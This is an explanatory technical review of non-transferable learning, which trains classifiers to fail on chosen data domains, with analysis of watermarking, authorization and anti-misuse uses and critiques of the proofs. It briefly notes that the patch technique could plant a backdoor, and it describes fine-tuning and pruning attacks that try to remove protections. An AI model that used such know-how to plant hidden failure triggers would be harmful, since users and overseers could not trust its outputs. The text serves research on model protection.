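# Non-transferable learning: training a model to fail on chosen domains and work on the rest

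## What is non-transferable learning and what is it for?

Non-transferable learning trains a machine-learning model to work on data its owner chooses and fail on other data, even data similar enough that an ordinary model could handle it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea for image classifiers in *Non-Transferable Learning*. One of their tests uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in plain greyscale, and MNIST-M, which lays MNIST digits over varied backgrounds. After ordinary training on MNIST-M, a classifier correctly labelled 91.3% of new MNIST-M images and 97.0% of MNIST images, which it had not trained on. After non-transferable training, the same kind of network still scored 89.2% on MNIST-M but only 11.7% on MNIST, roughly what random guessing would score.

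This pair shows the largest fall that Wang, Xu and colleagues report. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the MNIST-M score varied by one to two points between runs. The 2.1-point loss on MNIST-M is therefore close to the normal variation, while the 85-point loss on MNIST is far larger. In other pairs, an ordinary classifier is already less accurate on the blocked domain, so its accuracy has less room to fall. For example, an ordinary classifier for USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, gets only 26.8% of street-view house numbers right, and non-transferable training lowers that to 8.6%.

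### Domains, networks and scores

Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, define a domain by its space of possible inputs, its set of labels, and the joint probability distribution over the two. MNIST and MNIST-M have the same ten labels but differ in which images are likely to appear. The source domain is the authorised data, on which the model has to stay accurate. In the opening case it is MNIST-M. The restricted domain is the data on which the owner wants the model to fail, here MNIST. Papers also call it the target, unauthorised or auxiliary domain.

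A neural classifier has two parts. The lower part, the feature extractor, turns an input into a vector of numbers called features, and the upper part, the classifier head, turns those features into a probability for each class. Either part can learn to fail on the restricted domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that if only the head has learned to fail, the features of the two domains may still look alike, and anyone with a few labelled samples from the restricted domain can easily repair the head.

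Most of this work measures error during training with the KL loss, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the true label puts all its probability on one class, the divergence between label and prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is zero when p is 1, about 2.3 when a ten-class model spreads its probability evenly, and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

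Source accuracy and restricted accuracy are the shares of correct answers on the source and restricted domains. Source accuracy should stay where ordinary training would put it, while restricted accuracy should fall to chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. When classes are equally common, chance level is one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for digits. Accuracy far below chance gives no extra protection. A model that always answers with the next class up scores 0%, but a user who notices the pattern can recover every correct answer by going back one class.

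### Why ordinary models carry over

Nobody trained the first MNIST-M classifier to read MNIST. It did so because features that pick out a pen stroke against a cluttered background also pick it out against a plain one. Zeng and Lu draw on a standard result from the theory of domain adaptation, due to Ben-David and co-workers, that puts this in general terms. For any classifier of a given type,

restricted error ≤ source error + ½ × (distance between the domains) + C.

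The distance term measures how well models of that type could tell the two domains apart. C is the combined error of the single classifier that does best across both domains. It is small when the same rules work for both. Ordinary training lowers the source error, so if the domains are close and C is small, the restricted error must also be low, even if the owner wants it to be high.

Two established fields work to strengthen this effect. Domain adaptation improves a model on a new domain from which the trainer has some samples, usually without labels. Domain generalisation aims for good performance on domains from which the trainer has no samples. A common method in both is to make the features of different domains look alike, which shrinks the distance term. Non-transferable learning uses the same tools to push the features apart.

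The bound gives weaker support in that direction, because raising an upper limit on the restricted error allows the error to rise but doesn't force it to. Whether a given model fails on a given domain therefore has to be measured. Zeng and Lu offer the argument as a hypothesis and test it by experiment.

### The general objective

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey and benchmark of the field, write most existing methods as variants of one training problem. Find the model parameters that minimise

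(average loss on the source domain) − λ × (average loss on the restricted domain).

The first term is ordinary supervised learning. The second term has a minus sign, so training tries to raise the error on restricted data. The weight λ sets how much source accuracy the owner will give up to do this. When λ is zero, training produces an ordinary classifier.

This objective is unstable as written, because the source loss cannot go below zero but the restricted loss can rise without limit. Suppose a ten-class model has already reached chance accuracy on the restricted domain, with a loss of about 2.3. The owner gains nothing from making its wrong answers more confident. Yet cutting the probability of the correct class from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the loss to about 9.2, which greatly improves the objective. If λ is large, this can outweigh any remaining improvement on the source domain, and source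 accuracy suffers.

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to the gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the model. For the cross-entropy loss, the same −log p, the gradient at each output of the network equals the predicted probability minus the true one. In ordinary training this difference shrinks as the model improves, so the steps get smaller and training settles. When training is reversed to raise the loss, the difference grows as the model gets worse, and training easily diverges.

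There are two common fixes. One is to cap the restricted loss so that it stops counting once it is large enough, as Wang, Xu and colleagues do. The other is to replace the goal of being as wrong as possible with one the model can reach, such as a particular wrong label or equal probability for every class. Hong and colleagues find that methods with a reachable goal converge better.

### What the owner knows about the restricted data

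How an owner can apply the objective depends on what data they have. In the easiest case, the owner has labelled samples from the restricted domain and can compute the second term directly. Wang, Chi and colleagues argue in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (2023) that this is often unrealistic, because labelling images costs money and an owner who wants to exclude many domains has to pay for each one. In the middle case, the owner has restricted samples without labels. They can't compute the loss against the true label, so the method has to use the features or guessed labels instead.

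Both of these belong to the target-specified setting, in which the owner knows the restricted domain and has samples from it. In the source-only setting, the owner has only the source data and wants the model to fail everywhere else. The owner cannot sample every other domain, so source-only methods build a substitute from the source data, usually by generating or distorting images. Wang, Chi and colleagues suggest a parallel with the fields that pursue the opposite aim. Labelled restricted data corresponds to ordinary supervised learning, unlabelled data to domain adaptation, and no data to domain generalisation.

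Nearly all of this work also assumes that the two domains share the same classes, so a "7" is a "7" in both and only its appearance changes. Wang, Chi and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that a model naturally does badly on classes it wasn't trained on. That is true of a model used as released, but much less true of one that a user trains further, because a new head can learn new classes from the old features. Deng and colleagues therefore drop the assumption and protect a classifier for ten ImageNet classes against being adapted to the ten different classes of CIFAR-10.

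### Proving ownership

A trained model can be expensive to make and easy to copy, so owners want a way to show that a copy is theirs. They usually use a watermark, which is either a pattern in the model's parameters or an odd response that the owner has trained the model to give to special inputs. Further training often removes the watermark.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use non-transferable learning for the same purpose. The owner adds a faint patch to the source images, treats the patched images as the restricted domain, and trains the model to fail on them. The patch raises the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even, by 20 (out of 255) for plain digits and by 80 or 100 for busier pictures. To test a suspect copy, the owner runs it on images with and without the patch. On MNIST, an ordinary model scored 99.5% on both, while the non-transferable model scored 98.9% on clean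 images and 10.2% on patched ones.

The stronger patches also lower the accuracy of ordinary models, for example from 96.8% to 87.4% on a set of synthetic digits, but the non-transferable model fell to 11.6% on the same set, so the two are still easy to tell apart. A larger problem is that Wang, Xu and colleagues leave the "unforgeability and uniqueness" of the patch to later work. A rival might find another pattern that makes the same model fail and claim it as their own mark. The researchers also acknowledge that a malicious trainer could use the technique to plant a backdoor, a patch that makes a model fail on command.

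### Limiting a model to authorised data

Non-transferable learning can be used to decide which data a model will work on. Wang, Xu and colleagues call this "applicability authorization", and most of the field's vocabulary comes from it. Their example is a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to be useless for teenagers. Zeng and Lu describe an application that lets members query the model on all the data and regular users on only a limited range.

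An older approach, by comparison, is to encrypt the network with a key. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate key for each parameter of a trained network from one master key, then scrambles each parameter with its key, using a substitution table from standard cryptography. Users have to supply the master key with every query. The network has its full accuracy with the right key and classifies at random with a wrong one. An attacker who retrained the scrambled network on a tenth of the original training data still got random answers.

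Encryption therefore controls who can use the model but not what they use it for, since a paying customer or anyone with a leaked key can run the unlocked network on any data. Non-transferable learning instead lets anyone who has the model run it, but makes it work only on some inputs. Its drawback is that the working parameters are exposed, which gives an attacker a much better starting point than encrypted ones. *Say No to Freeloader* (2024) treats applicability authorization as an extension of key-based authorization, and the two can be combined. Zeng and Lu's text classifier has a secret key that restores its accuracy on the restricted domain, so members and regular users can share one model.

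Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried using a patch to authorise images. The source domain is the images with the patch, and the restricted domain includes the same images without it. A model trained this way on MNIST scored 98.5% on patched MNIST images and 11.6% on bare ones. Wang, Chi and colleagues object that an attacker could copy the patch onto unauthorised images. In the original experiments, accuracy on images from other digit sets mostly stayed near chance even with the patch, though it reached 42.7% in the worst case. This does not protect against someone who adds the patch to bare images from the source dataset.

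Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, but researchers have also applied the idea to newer models. *SIF* (2026), a paper on tracing stolen vision-language models, describes IP-CLIP, which adds a prompt module to a frozen vision-language model to restrict its use on unauthorised domains. *SIF* also notes that IP-CLIP does not address what happens when downstream users modify the model.

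### Limiting harmful use

The restricted domain can also be a task that the owner considers dangerous or unethical. Deng and colleagues give the examples of inferring sexual orientation with a classifier and generating sexually explicit or violent images. For language models, Hong and colleagues propose treating data that teaches safe behavior as the source domain and harmful requests as the restricted domain.

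This use is the most demanding. A customer who finds that a commercial model fails on the wrong data may buy another, but someone who has a copy of the model and wants to misuse it will try to remove the failure by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. Deng and colleagues therefore also require that fine-tuning the protected model take as much effort as training a new one from scratch. *Patronus* (2025), which defends image generators, groups the two aims as "protective denial learning" and notes that existing work on resisting fine-tuning concentrates on simple classification tasks.

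*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pursues the same goal in language models by a different method, suppressing unwanted knowledge during a model's initial training. The paper uses medical text as the test case. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as when the developers had only filtered such text out of the training data.

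### The image datasets

The same few image collections recur in most of the experiments.

- **Digits** are five sets with the classes 0 to 9: MNIST, USPS and MNIST-M, already described, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and SYN-D (synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds).
- **CIFAR10 and STL10** are sets of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the first with 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels and the second with 5,000 of 96×96. They have nine classes in common, and French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, whose procedure Wang, Xu and colleagues follow, drop the odd one from each, which puts chance at about 11%.
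- **VisDA** pairs 152,397 synthetic images, which Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, rendered from computer models of objects, with 55,388 real photographs in the same 12 classes, so that chance is about 8%.
- **Office-31** shows 31 kinds of office object in pictures from Amazon, from a webcam and from a digital SLR camera, and chance there is about 3%.

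## How does the original method use labelled restricted data?

Wang, Xu and colleagues designed their method for an owner with labelled images from both the source and restricted domains. They train on 8,000 images from each domain and test on 1,000 held-out images from each. The networks are standard image classifiers: VGG-11 for digits, VGG-13 for CIFAR10 and STL10, and ResNet-50 or VGG-19 for VisDA. All start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

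Training lowers the error on source images and raises it on restricted images, as in the general objective. It also pushes the features of the two domains apart. The researchers justify this with an information-theoretic argument that has serious gaps, but the method worked well in their experiments.

### Making the features depend on the domain

Mutual information, written I(a; b), is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty about the label is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Features that fully determine the class therefore have about 2.3 nats of mutual information with the label, and features unrelated to the class have none.

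The information bottleneck is a theory of what makes features good. Let x be the input, y the label and z the features. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call z sufficient if it keeps all the information in x about y, and minimal if it keeps as little else as possible. A nuisance n is anything that affects the input but carries no information about the label, such as the rotation of an object in a picture. The features z are invariant to n if they are independent of it.

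Invariance helps an ordinary model carry over to new data. Wang, Xu and colleagues want to prevent this for restricted data. They treat the domain as the nuisance n, with n = 0 for a source image and n = 1 for a restricted one, and try to increase I(z; n), the mutual information between the features z and the domain. The more the features depend on the domain, the more easily the network can treat the two domains differently.

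Their Proposition 1 relates this quantity to two others:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n).

The last term is the class information that the features carry within a domain, averaged over the two domains. The proof uses the fact that the network computes the features from the image alone. Processing cannot add information, so the features hold at least as much information about the image as about its label and domain together, or I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n). The right-hand side equals I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), and rearranging gives the proposition.

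The researchers use this to guide training. They leave I(z; x) alone and reduce I(z; y | n), which makes the right-hand side larger. They reduce the class information only on the restricted domain because the model has to stay accurate on the source domain.

The inequality is correct, but like the domain adaptation bound it gives only an upper limit, and raising that limit doesn't force I(z; n) up. This kind of inequality was originally used to reduce nuisance information. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) describes how to make features invariant by reducing the information they hold about the input while keeping what the task needs. This lowers the limit, and a low enough limit forces I(z; n) down. The same paper shows that the limit is nearly exact for one particular nuisance, which need not be the domain.

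The limit is also far too loose to matter in this setting. If the network gives each of the 16,000 training images its own distinct features, I(z; x) is log 16,000, or about 9.7 nats. Class information is at most 2.3 nats, so the limit is at least 7.4 nats. Removing all class information from the restricted half would raise it to about 8.5 nats. But the domain index has only two values, so I(z; n) can never exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats, and raising the limit does not affect it.

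### Raising the error on restricted images

The first version of the training loss is

L_S − min(β, α · L_A),

where L_S is the average KL loss on source images, L_A is the average KL loss on restricted images, α is 0.1 and β is 1.0. This is the general objective with a cap, which keeps the restricted loss from swamping the source loss. Once α · L_A reaches 1.0, the second term becomes a constant with zero gradient, and further training steps only improve source accuracy. If those steps pull the restricted loss back below the cap, the second term starts to act again.

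With these values the cap takes effect when L_A reaches 10, which is far above the chance level of 2.3 and corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the correct class. So the cap stops the loss from growing without limit, but only well after the model's answers have become useless.

Wang, Xu and colleagues write the divergence with the prediction first and the label second. This is a small problem with the notation because, read literally, the divergence would be infinite whenever the model gave a wrong class any probability. The standard routine in PyTorch, the software they used, puts the label first, which gives the usual −log p.

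Their Theorem 1 is meant to connect this loss to the information argument. It states that the class information in the features, I(z; y), falls when the KL loss rises, but both steps of the proof fail.

In the first step they assume that information flows from the features z to the prediction ŷ and then to the label y, but in a classifier the label comes first. The label shapes the image, the network turns the image into features, and the head turns the features into a prediction. Achille and Soatto use this order in their own definitions. Because processing cannot add information, the assumed order would give I(z; y) ≤ I(ŷ; y), so reducing the information in the predictions would also reduce it in the features. The correct order gives I(ŷ; y) ≤ I(z; y), so the features can keep all their class information while the predictions lose theirs. This would happen, for example, if the head ignored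 its input and always answered "4".

In the second step they argue that the information in the predictions falls as the predictions get worse, but this holds only down to chance level. The earlier model that always answers with the true class plus one can have a KL loss as high as the cap allows, yet its answers carry the full 2.3 nats. The proof also contains a sign error, probably a misprint, so the printed derivative implies that information rises as correct answers become rarer.

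A high loss on the restricted domain therefore guarantees only that the model answers wrongly there. Its features may still contain information about the class, which anyone who has the model could use by attaching a new head.

### Pushing the features apart

Wang, Xu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. The capped KL term alone might change only the head, which an attacker can easily repair. To prevent this, they want to increase I(z; n) in the extractor. That quantity is difficult to compute during training, so they instead use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the distributions of two sets of feature vectors.

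MMD relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two feature vectors. The kernel in the paper is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If s and s′ are features of source images and r and r′ are features of restricted images, then

MMD = average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(s, r) + average k(r, r′).

The first and last averages measure similarity within each domain, and the middle one measures similarity across domains. If the two sets of features have the same distribution, the terms cancel and MMD is zero.

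Suppose each image has a single feature, the two source images have values 0 and 0.2, and the two restricted images have values 0.1 and 0.3. Counting every pair, including each image with itself, the average similarity is 0.980 within each domain and 0.971 across domains, so MMD is 0.980 − 2 × 0.971 + 0.980, or about 0.02. If the restricted images instead have values 3 and 3.2, the average within each domain stays the same, but the average across domains falls to about 0.0002 and MMD rises to about 1.96.

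The largest possible value is 2, so there is almost nothing left to gain. The gradient is also very small when two points are already far apart. For this kernel, the gradient pushes points at distance d apart with magnitude 2d · exp(−d²), which is about 0.2 at a distance of 0.1, peaks at 0.86 near 0.7, and falls to 0.0007 at a distance of 3.

This flat region is a serious obstacle with realistic features, because squared distances add up over many dimensions. If two images differ by only 0.1 on each of 512 features, their squared distance is 5.12 and the kernel value is about 0.006. Nearly every pair of images would then count as unrelated, even within one domain, and MMD would provide almost no gradient from the start of training.

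Wang, Xu and colleagues actually use five kernels, according to their appendix. They follow *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015), which used a multi-kernel MMD for the opposite purpose, to adapt a network to a new domain. Each kernel divides the squared distance by a bandwidth, which sets the scale at which two points count as close. The bandwidths are multiples (¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4) of a base value computed from the data, so multiplying every feature by 100 leaves the result unchanged. The exact choice matters little. When the researchers varied the number of kernels and the spacing of their bandwidths in the source-only version of the method, average accuracy changed by no more than about 0.3 points.

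### The full loss and its two caps

The final training loss combines the pieces:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis), where L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD).

Both weights, α and α′, are 0.1, and both caps, β and β′, are 1.0. The caps are meant to stop either the restricted loss or the MMD from dominating the objective and disturbing convergence.

The inner cap, β′, has no effect at these settings because the MMD's own upper limit keeps a tenth of it below 1.0. With the single printed kernel, MMD is at most 2, so a tenth of it is at most 0.2. With five kernels, the maximum depends on how they are combined. *da metrics*, a separate public code project for measuring the distance between domains, uses the same bandwidth rule and adds the five kernels together. MMD is then largest when each domain's features shrink to a single point. The base bandwidth is about half the squared distance between the two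 points, so the five kernels across domains give exp(−8), exp(−4), exp(−2), exp(−1) and exp(−0.5), which sum to about 1.13. Within each domain they sum to 5. MMD is therefore 5 − 2.26 + 5, or about 7.7, and a tenth of that is 0.77. If the implementation averages the kernels instead, the maximum is about 1.5, a tenth of which is 0.15.

The outer cap, β, can take effect, but at a higher L_A than in the first version of the loss. Even when the summed MMD is at its maximum, L_A must reach 13 for the product to reach 1.0. With the single kernel, L_A would have to reach 50.

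Neither theorem calls for multiplying L_A by L_dis, but because of the product, wrong answers on the restricted domain reduce the total loss mainly when the features also separate. With a restricted loss of 2.3, which is chance level, and the feature values from the example above, the second term is about 0.0004 when the domains overlap (MMD 0.02) and about 0.045, a hundred times larger, when they are well apart (MMD 1.96). A model that changes only its head therefore reduces the loss very little.

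### Separated features can still contain the class

According to the researchers' Theorem 2, I(z; n) rises as MMD rises towards its maximum. The proof assumes equal numbers of samples from each domain and features spread symmetrically around their centres. The conclusion is plausible, and the researchers also checked it directly during training on MNIST. They fitted small networks to predict an image's domain from its features, used those predictions to estimate I(z; n), and found that the estimate rose as training went on.

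So the features did come to depend on the domain, but that doesn't mean they lost information about the class. In the worked example, suppose that a "3" and an "8" have features 0 and 0.2 in the source domain, and 3 and 3.2 in the restricted domain. MMD is close to its maximum, and a network could identify the domain perfectly from the features. Yet the two digits are equally far apart in both domains, and a new head that subtracted 3 from its input would classify the restricted digits as accurately as the source digits.

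Domain adaptation theory also shows that the distance between two domains doesn't determine whether a model can transfer from one to the other. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares two constructed problems. In one, every classifier in the family studied that has a source error below one half makes no errors on the new domain. In the other, even a classifier with no source errors is likely to do badly there. Yet the f-divergence, a family of distances that includes KL divergence, is infinite in both problems, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, is the same in both.

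Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, raise a related objection. Their example is a wildlife park that photographs camels in the desert and sheep on grassland, and wants a classifier that a zoo cannot use. Ideally, the model would rely on the animals in the park's pictures and only on the surroundings in the zoo's. But the 2022 loss doesn't distinguish an animal from its background. The model can satisfy it by associating desert with camels in the park's pictures and treating the animal as uninformative in the zoo's. They call the latter "fake independence", because the animal does determine the label. They argue that such a model is vulnerable to small changes in the data and to an attacker who disguises one domain as the other.

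They also define a successful method as one that makes the restricted features statistically independent of both the source features and the labels. The 2022 argument depends on independence from the labels but doesn't establish it. This condition is demanding because it means that no new head, however well trained, could use the features to predict the labels.

### Results on digits and photographs

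Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair of the five digit sets. The table gives percent accuracy after ordinary training and then after non-transferable training. Columns show the domain a model was trained on and rows show the test domain, so the cells where the two match give source accuracy.

| Tested on | Trained on MNIST | Trained on USPS | Trained on SVHN | Trained on MNIST-M | Trained on SYN-D |
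|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 → 97.9 | 84.7 → 8.6 | 52.0 → 9.5 | 97.0 → 11.7 | 60.4 → 10.7 |
| USPS | 86.4 → 14.5 | 99.8 → 98.8 | 69.0 → 14.2 | 80.0 → 13.7 | 74.6 → 6.8 |
| SVHN | 33.3 → 13.1 | 26.8 → 8.6 | 89.5 → 88.4 | 47.8 → 19.1 | 37.8 → 8.3 |
| MNIST-M | 57.4 → 9.8 | 31.5 → 9.8 | 34.7 → 10.2 | 91.3 → 89.2 | 35.0 → 12.5 |
| SYN-D | 35.7 → 8.9 | 37.5 → 8.8 | 55.1 → 11.6 | 45.5 → 10.2 | 97.2 → 96.1 |

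Restricted accuracy ended within a few points of chance in nearly every pair. The worst case was the MNIST-M model, which still got 19.1% right on SVHN. The researchers report an average drop of about 80% relative to an ordinary model's accuracy. Averaged over the 20 pairs, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 11.0%. A fall to chance (10%) would have been a relative drop of about 82%, so the method achieved nearly all of the possible reduction.

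Accuracy on the source domain fell by 1.0% to 2.3% in relative terms. With 1,000 test images, one point is ten images. On MNIST and USPS, the one-point drop is larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 points. On SVHN and SYN-D, the drop is about the same size as the variation between runs. But accuracy fell on all five sets, so a small real drop seems likely.

The results on photographs are similar. An ordinary VGG-19 network trained on VisDA's synthetic images scored 93.4% on them and 45.2% on the real photographs. After non-transferable training, it scored 92.8% on the synthetic images and 8.9% on the real ones, where random guessing would score about 8%. A model trained on STL10 to fail on CIFAR10 scored 85.4% on STL10 and 9.4% on CIFAR10.

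The models scored around 10% on restricted images, whereas a model that learned to be wrong on every image would score close to 0%. They may be giving nearly the same answer to every restricted image, in which case accuracy would be close to that class's share of the test set. This would explain why MNIST models trained with very different weights all scored between 14.2% and 14.5% on USPS. The cap on the average loss allows this solution, because a fixed answer is wrong on most images. If this is right, the predictions carry no class information, unlike those of the "true class plus one" model, but it is still unclear what the features contain.

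### How much the weights matter

The researchers repeated three of the experiments with other values of α, keeping α′ at 0.1. Each column heading gives the source domain and then the restricted domain, and each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the two in the same order.

| α | MNIST, USPS | STL10, CIFAR10 | VisDA synthetic, VisDA real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.6 / 14.3 | 88.0 / 11.1 | 93.8 / 8.8 |
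| 0.05 | 98.2 / 14.2 | 87.6 / 12.2 | 94.9 / 8.9 |
| 0.10 | 97.9 / 14.5 | 85.4 / 9.4 | 94.4 / 11.3 |
| 0.20 | 97.7 / 14.2 | 82.9 / 8.7 | 93.5 / 8.7 |
| 0.50 | 97.6 / 14.3 | 83.0 / 12.1 | 93.2 / 9.8 |

A fifty-fold change in α made almost no difference to accuracy on the restricted data, so an owner doesn't have to tune this weight carefully to get the model to fail. Even smaller values might be enough, since the smallest one tested worked about as well as the default.

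There is reason to doubt that source accuracy falls as α grows, even on STL10, where the drop is clearest, from 88.0% to 82.9%. As long as the inner cap has no effect, the loss depends only on the product α × α′, so training with α = 0.05 and α′ = 0.1 is the same problem as training with α = 0.1 and α′ = 0.05. Wang, Xu and colleagues report both, each averaged over three runs, and on STL10 the source accuracies were 87.6% and 82.0%. That 5.6-point gap is as large as the whole apparent effect of α. On MNIST the two settings differ by only 0.6 points, and the decline as α grows, from 98.6% to 97.6%, is steadier but also small.

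The tables don't show how much the MMD term contributes, because the researchers don't report results for the first version of the loss, which lacks it. The smallest α′ they tried was 0.01, and setting it to zero wouldn't isolate MMD's effect, because MMD multiplies the restricted loss and both would be switched off. The case for adding MMD therefore rests on their argument about the head.

### The ownership test

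The same loss produces the watermark described earlier, where the restricted domain is the source images with a faint patch added. On CIFAR10, an ordinary model scored 89.2% on clean images and 81.7% on patched ones, while the non-transferable model scored 88.9% and 14.8%. A few hundred patched test images would be more than enough to distinguish the two models.

A thief would try to remove the mark, so the researchers ran six known removal methods on the protected models. The four fine-tuning methods each ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the attacker's data. The table shows CIFAR10 accuracy in percent after each attack.

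| Attack | What the attacker does | Patched | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.8 | 88.9 |
| FTAL | Fine-tunes the whole network on 30% of the training set | 13.5 | 89.0 |
| RTAL | Replaces the head with a random one, then fine-tunes as above | 14.9 | 88.8 |
| EWC | Fine-tunes as above, adjusting the learning rate to each parameter's importance | 15.0 | 89.4 |
| AU | Adds an equal number of images from similar domains, labelled by the stolen model | 14.8 | 89.5 |
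| Overwriting | Trains in a new watermark, a white 3×3 corner on one image in 15 | 14.3 | 88.8 |
| Pruning | Removes 70% of the parameters | 12.9 | 79.2 |

None of the attacks restored accuracy on patched images. The highest patched accuracy after any attack on the eight datasets was 16.3%, on VisDA. Only pruning seriously changed the model, and it made the stolen model less useful, lowering clean accuracy on SVHN from 89.0% to 56.7%.

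Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that further training on the main task leaves the failure in place because it depends on features largely unrelated to those the model uses for that task. They contrast this with an ordinary watermark, which a network memorises as a special case and tends to forget during further training.

The RTAL result gives some support to this. The attacker discards the old head and trains a new one on clean images. If the extractor still gave patched and clean images the same features, the new head would have classified both correctly. It got only 14.9% of the patched images right, so the failure was not confined to the old head, which is the outcome the MMD term is meant to produce.

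But none of the six attackers trained on patched images with correct labels, the data that would help them most. They had clean images from the source domain and, for AU, unlabelled images from similar domains. A thief who worked out the patch could easily make labelled patched images by adding it to clean images with known labels. The RTAL result doesn't cover this case, because a head trained on patched images might find class information that a head trained on clean images cannot use.

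The researchers also ran the attacks only against the patch, not on models that block a natural domain, such as the MNIST-M model that fails on MNIST. The test therefore doesn't show how well those models would resist a user who wants to read MNIST digits. Even an attacker with only source data may need less than the 30% used here. Hong and colleagues report in their survey that a later attack, TransNTL, destroyed the protection with less than 10% of the source data.

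## Can a domain classifier replace labels from the restricted domain?

The method of Wang, Xu and colleagues needs the correct label for every restricted image, and labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) is motivated by the same problem in domain adaptation, where the cost of labels often keeps people from applying machine learning to a new task. Text can be especially slow to label. For one common benchmark, someone has to read each pair of sentences and judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

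The owner collected both sets of data, so each text still has a known domain label. Zeng and Lu train on source texts with class labels and restricted texts without them, and use the domain labels to push the two sets of features apart. In their tests, accuracy on the restricted domain fell almost as far as it did with the labelled method.

### The three losses

The feature extractor is BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters in the version they use. BERT places a marker at the start of every input, and the 768 numbers that its last layer computes for that marker serve as the features of the whole text. The classifier head is a single linear layer that turns these 768 numbers into three class scores. Training minimises

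L = ω · L_CE + β · L_DC − λ · min(c, MMD).

L_CE is the usual −log p on source texts. L_DC is the loss of the domain classifier, a second linear layer that reads the same features and outputs a probability q that the text comes from the restricted domain:

L_DC = average of −log(1 − q) over source texts + average of −log q over restricted texts.

The last term is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the previous section, with the same kernel but capped at c = 10. The weights are ω = 1, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. With the kernel as printed, MMD cannot exceed 2, so the cap never takes effect and, with λ = 0.1, the MMD term can lower the total by at most 0.2. A domain classifier that cannot tell the domains apart has a loss of about 1.39, so with β = 0.5, perfect separation would lower the total by about 0.69.

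No term in this sum rewards wrong answers. The classifier head never receives restricted texts during training, and the method relies only on separating the domains to make the head fail on them.

### Why the domain loss separates the features

The gradient of L_DC updates the domain classifier, which learns a better boundary, and the extractor, which moves each text's features further onto their own side of that boundary. Both updates lower the same loss, so ordinary training makes them together.

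Domain adaptation uses the same classifier for the opposite purpose. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) put a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. As a result, the domain classifier learns to tell the domains apart while the extractor learns features that make them hard to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky remark that without the change of sign, training would make the features of the two domains dissimilar, which is the effect Zeng and Lu want.

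Ganin and colleagues also use the domain classifier's error rate ε on held-out texts to estimate the distance between the domains as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 2 for one that makes no mistakes. Their version of the domain adaptation bound adds this distance to the source error. When the classifier separates the domains perfectly, the upper limit on the restricted error is therefore above 100%, so the bound is consistent with any error rate.

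### A worked example

Suppose each text has two features, a and b, and there are two classes, "implies" and "contradicts". Feature a represents the meaning and is 1 for "implies" and −1 for "contradicts". Feature b differs slightly between domains and is 0.1 for source texts and −0.1 for restricted ones. The domain classifier uses only b and computes the probability that a text is from the source domain as 1/(1 + exp(−b)), which is 0.525 for a source text. Its loss is 0.64, only slightly better than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting a probability of 0.5.

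One training step of size 0.2 moves b from 0.1 to 0.195 for source texts and from −0.1 to −0.195 for restricted ones. With the gradient reversed, the same step moves b to 0.005 and −0.005, so the two domains have nearly the same value. Without the reversal, further steps keep moving the values apart. If they reach 3 and −3, the domain classifier assigns 95% probability to the correct domain for every text.

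Two possible classifier heads each output "implies" when their score is positive. Head 1's score is a, and head 2's score is a + b − 3.

| Text | Features before | Features after | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, implies | (1, 0.1) | (1, 3) | 1, implies | 1, implies |
| Source, contradicts | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, 3) | −1, contradicts | −1, contradicts |
| Restricted, implies | (1, −0.1) | (1, −3) | 1, implies | −5, contradicts |
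| Restricted, contradicts | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, −3) | −1, contradicts | −7, contradicts |

The two heads score identically on the source texts, so the source loss gives no basis for choosing between them. Although the domains are completely separated, head 1 classifies every restricted text correctly. Head 2 gives every restricted text the same answer and scores 50%, which is chance.

In practice, training is more likely to produce something like head 2. The head starts from random weights, and nothing in the source data trains it to ignore the direction that separates the domains. With 768 features, it is unlikely to ignore that direction exactly, and a large shift along it then outweighs the rest of the score. But this is only a tendency, and feature a survives in either case, so a new head could still recover every answer.

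### Results on text

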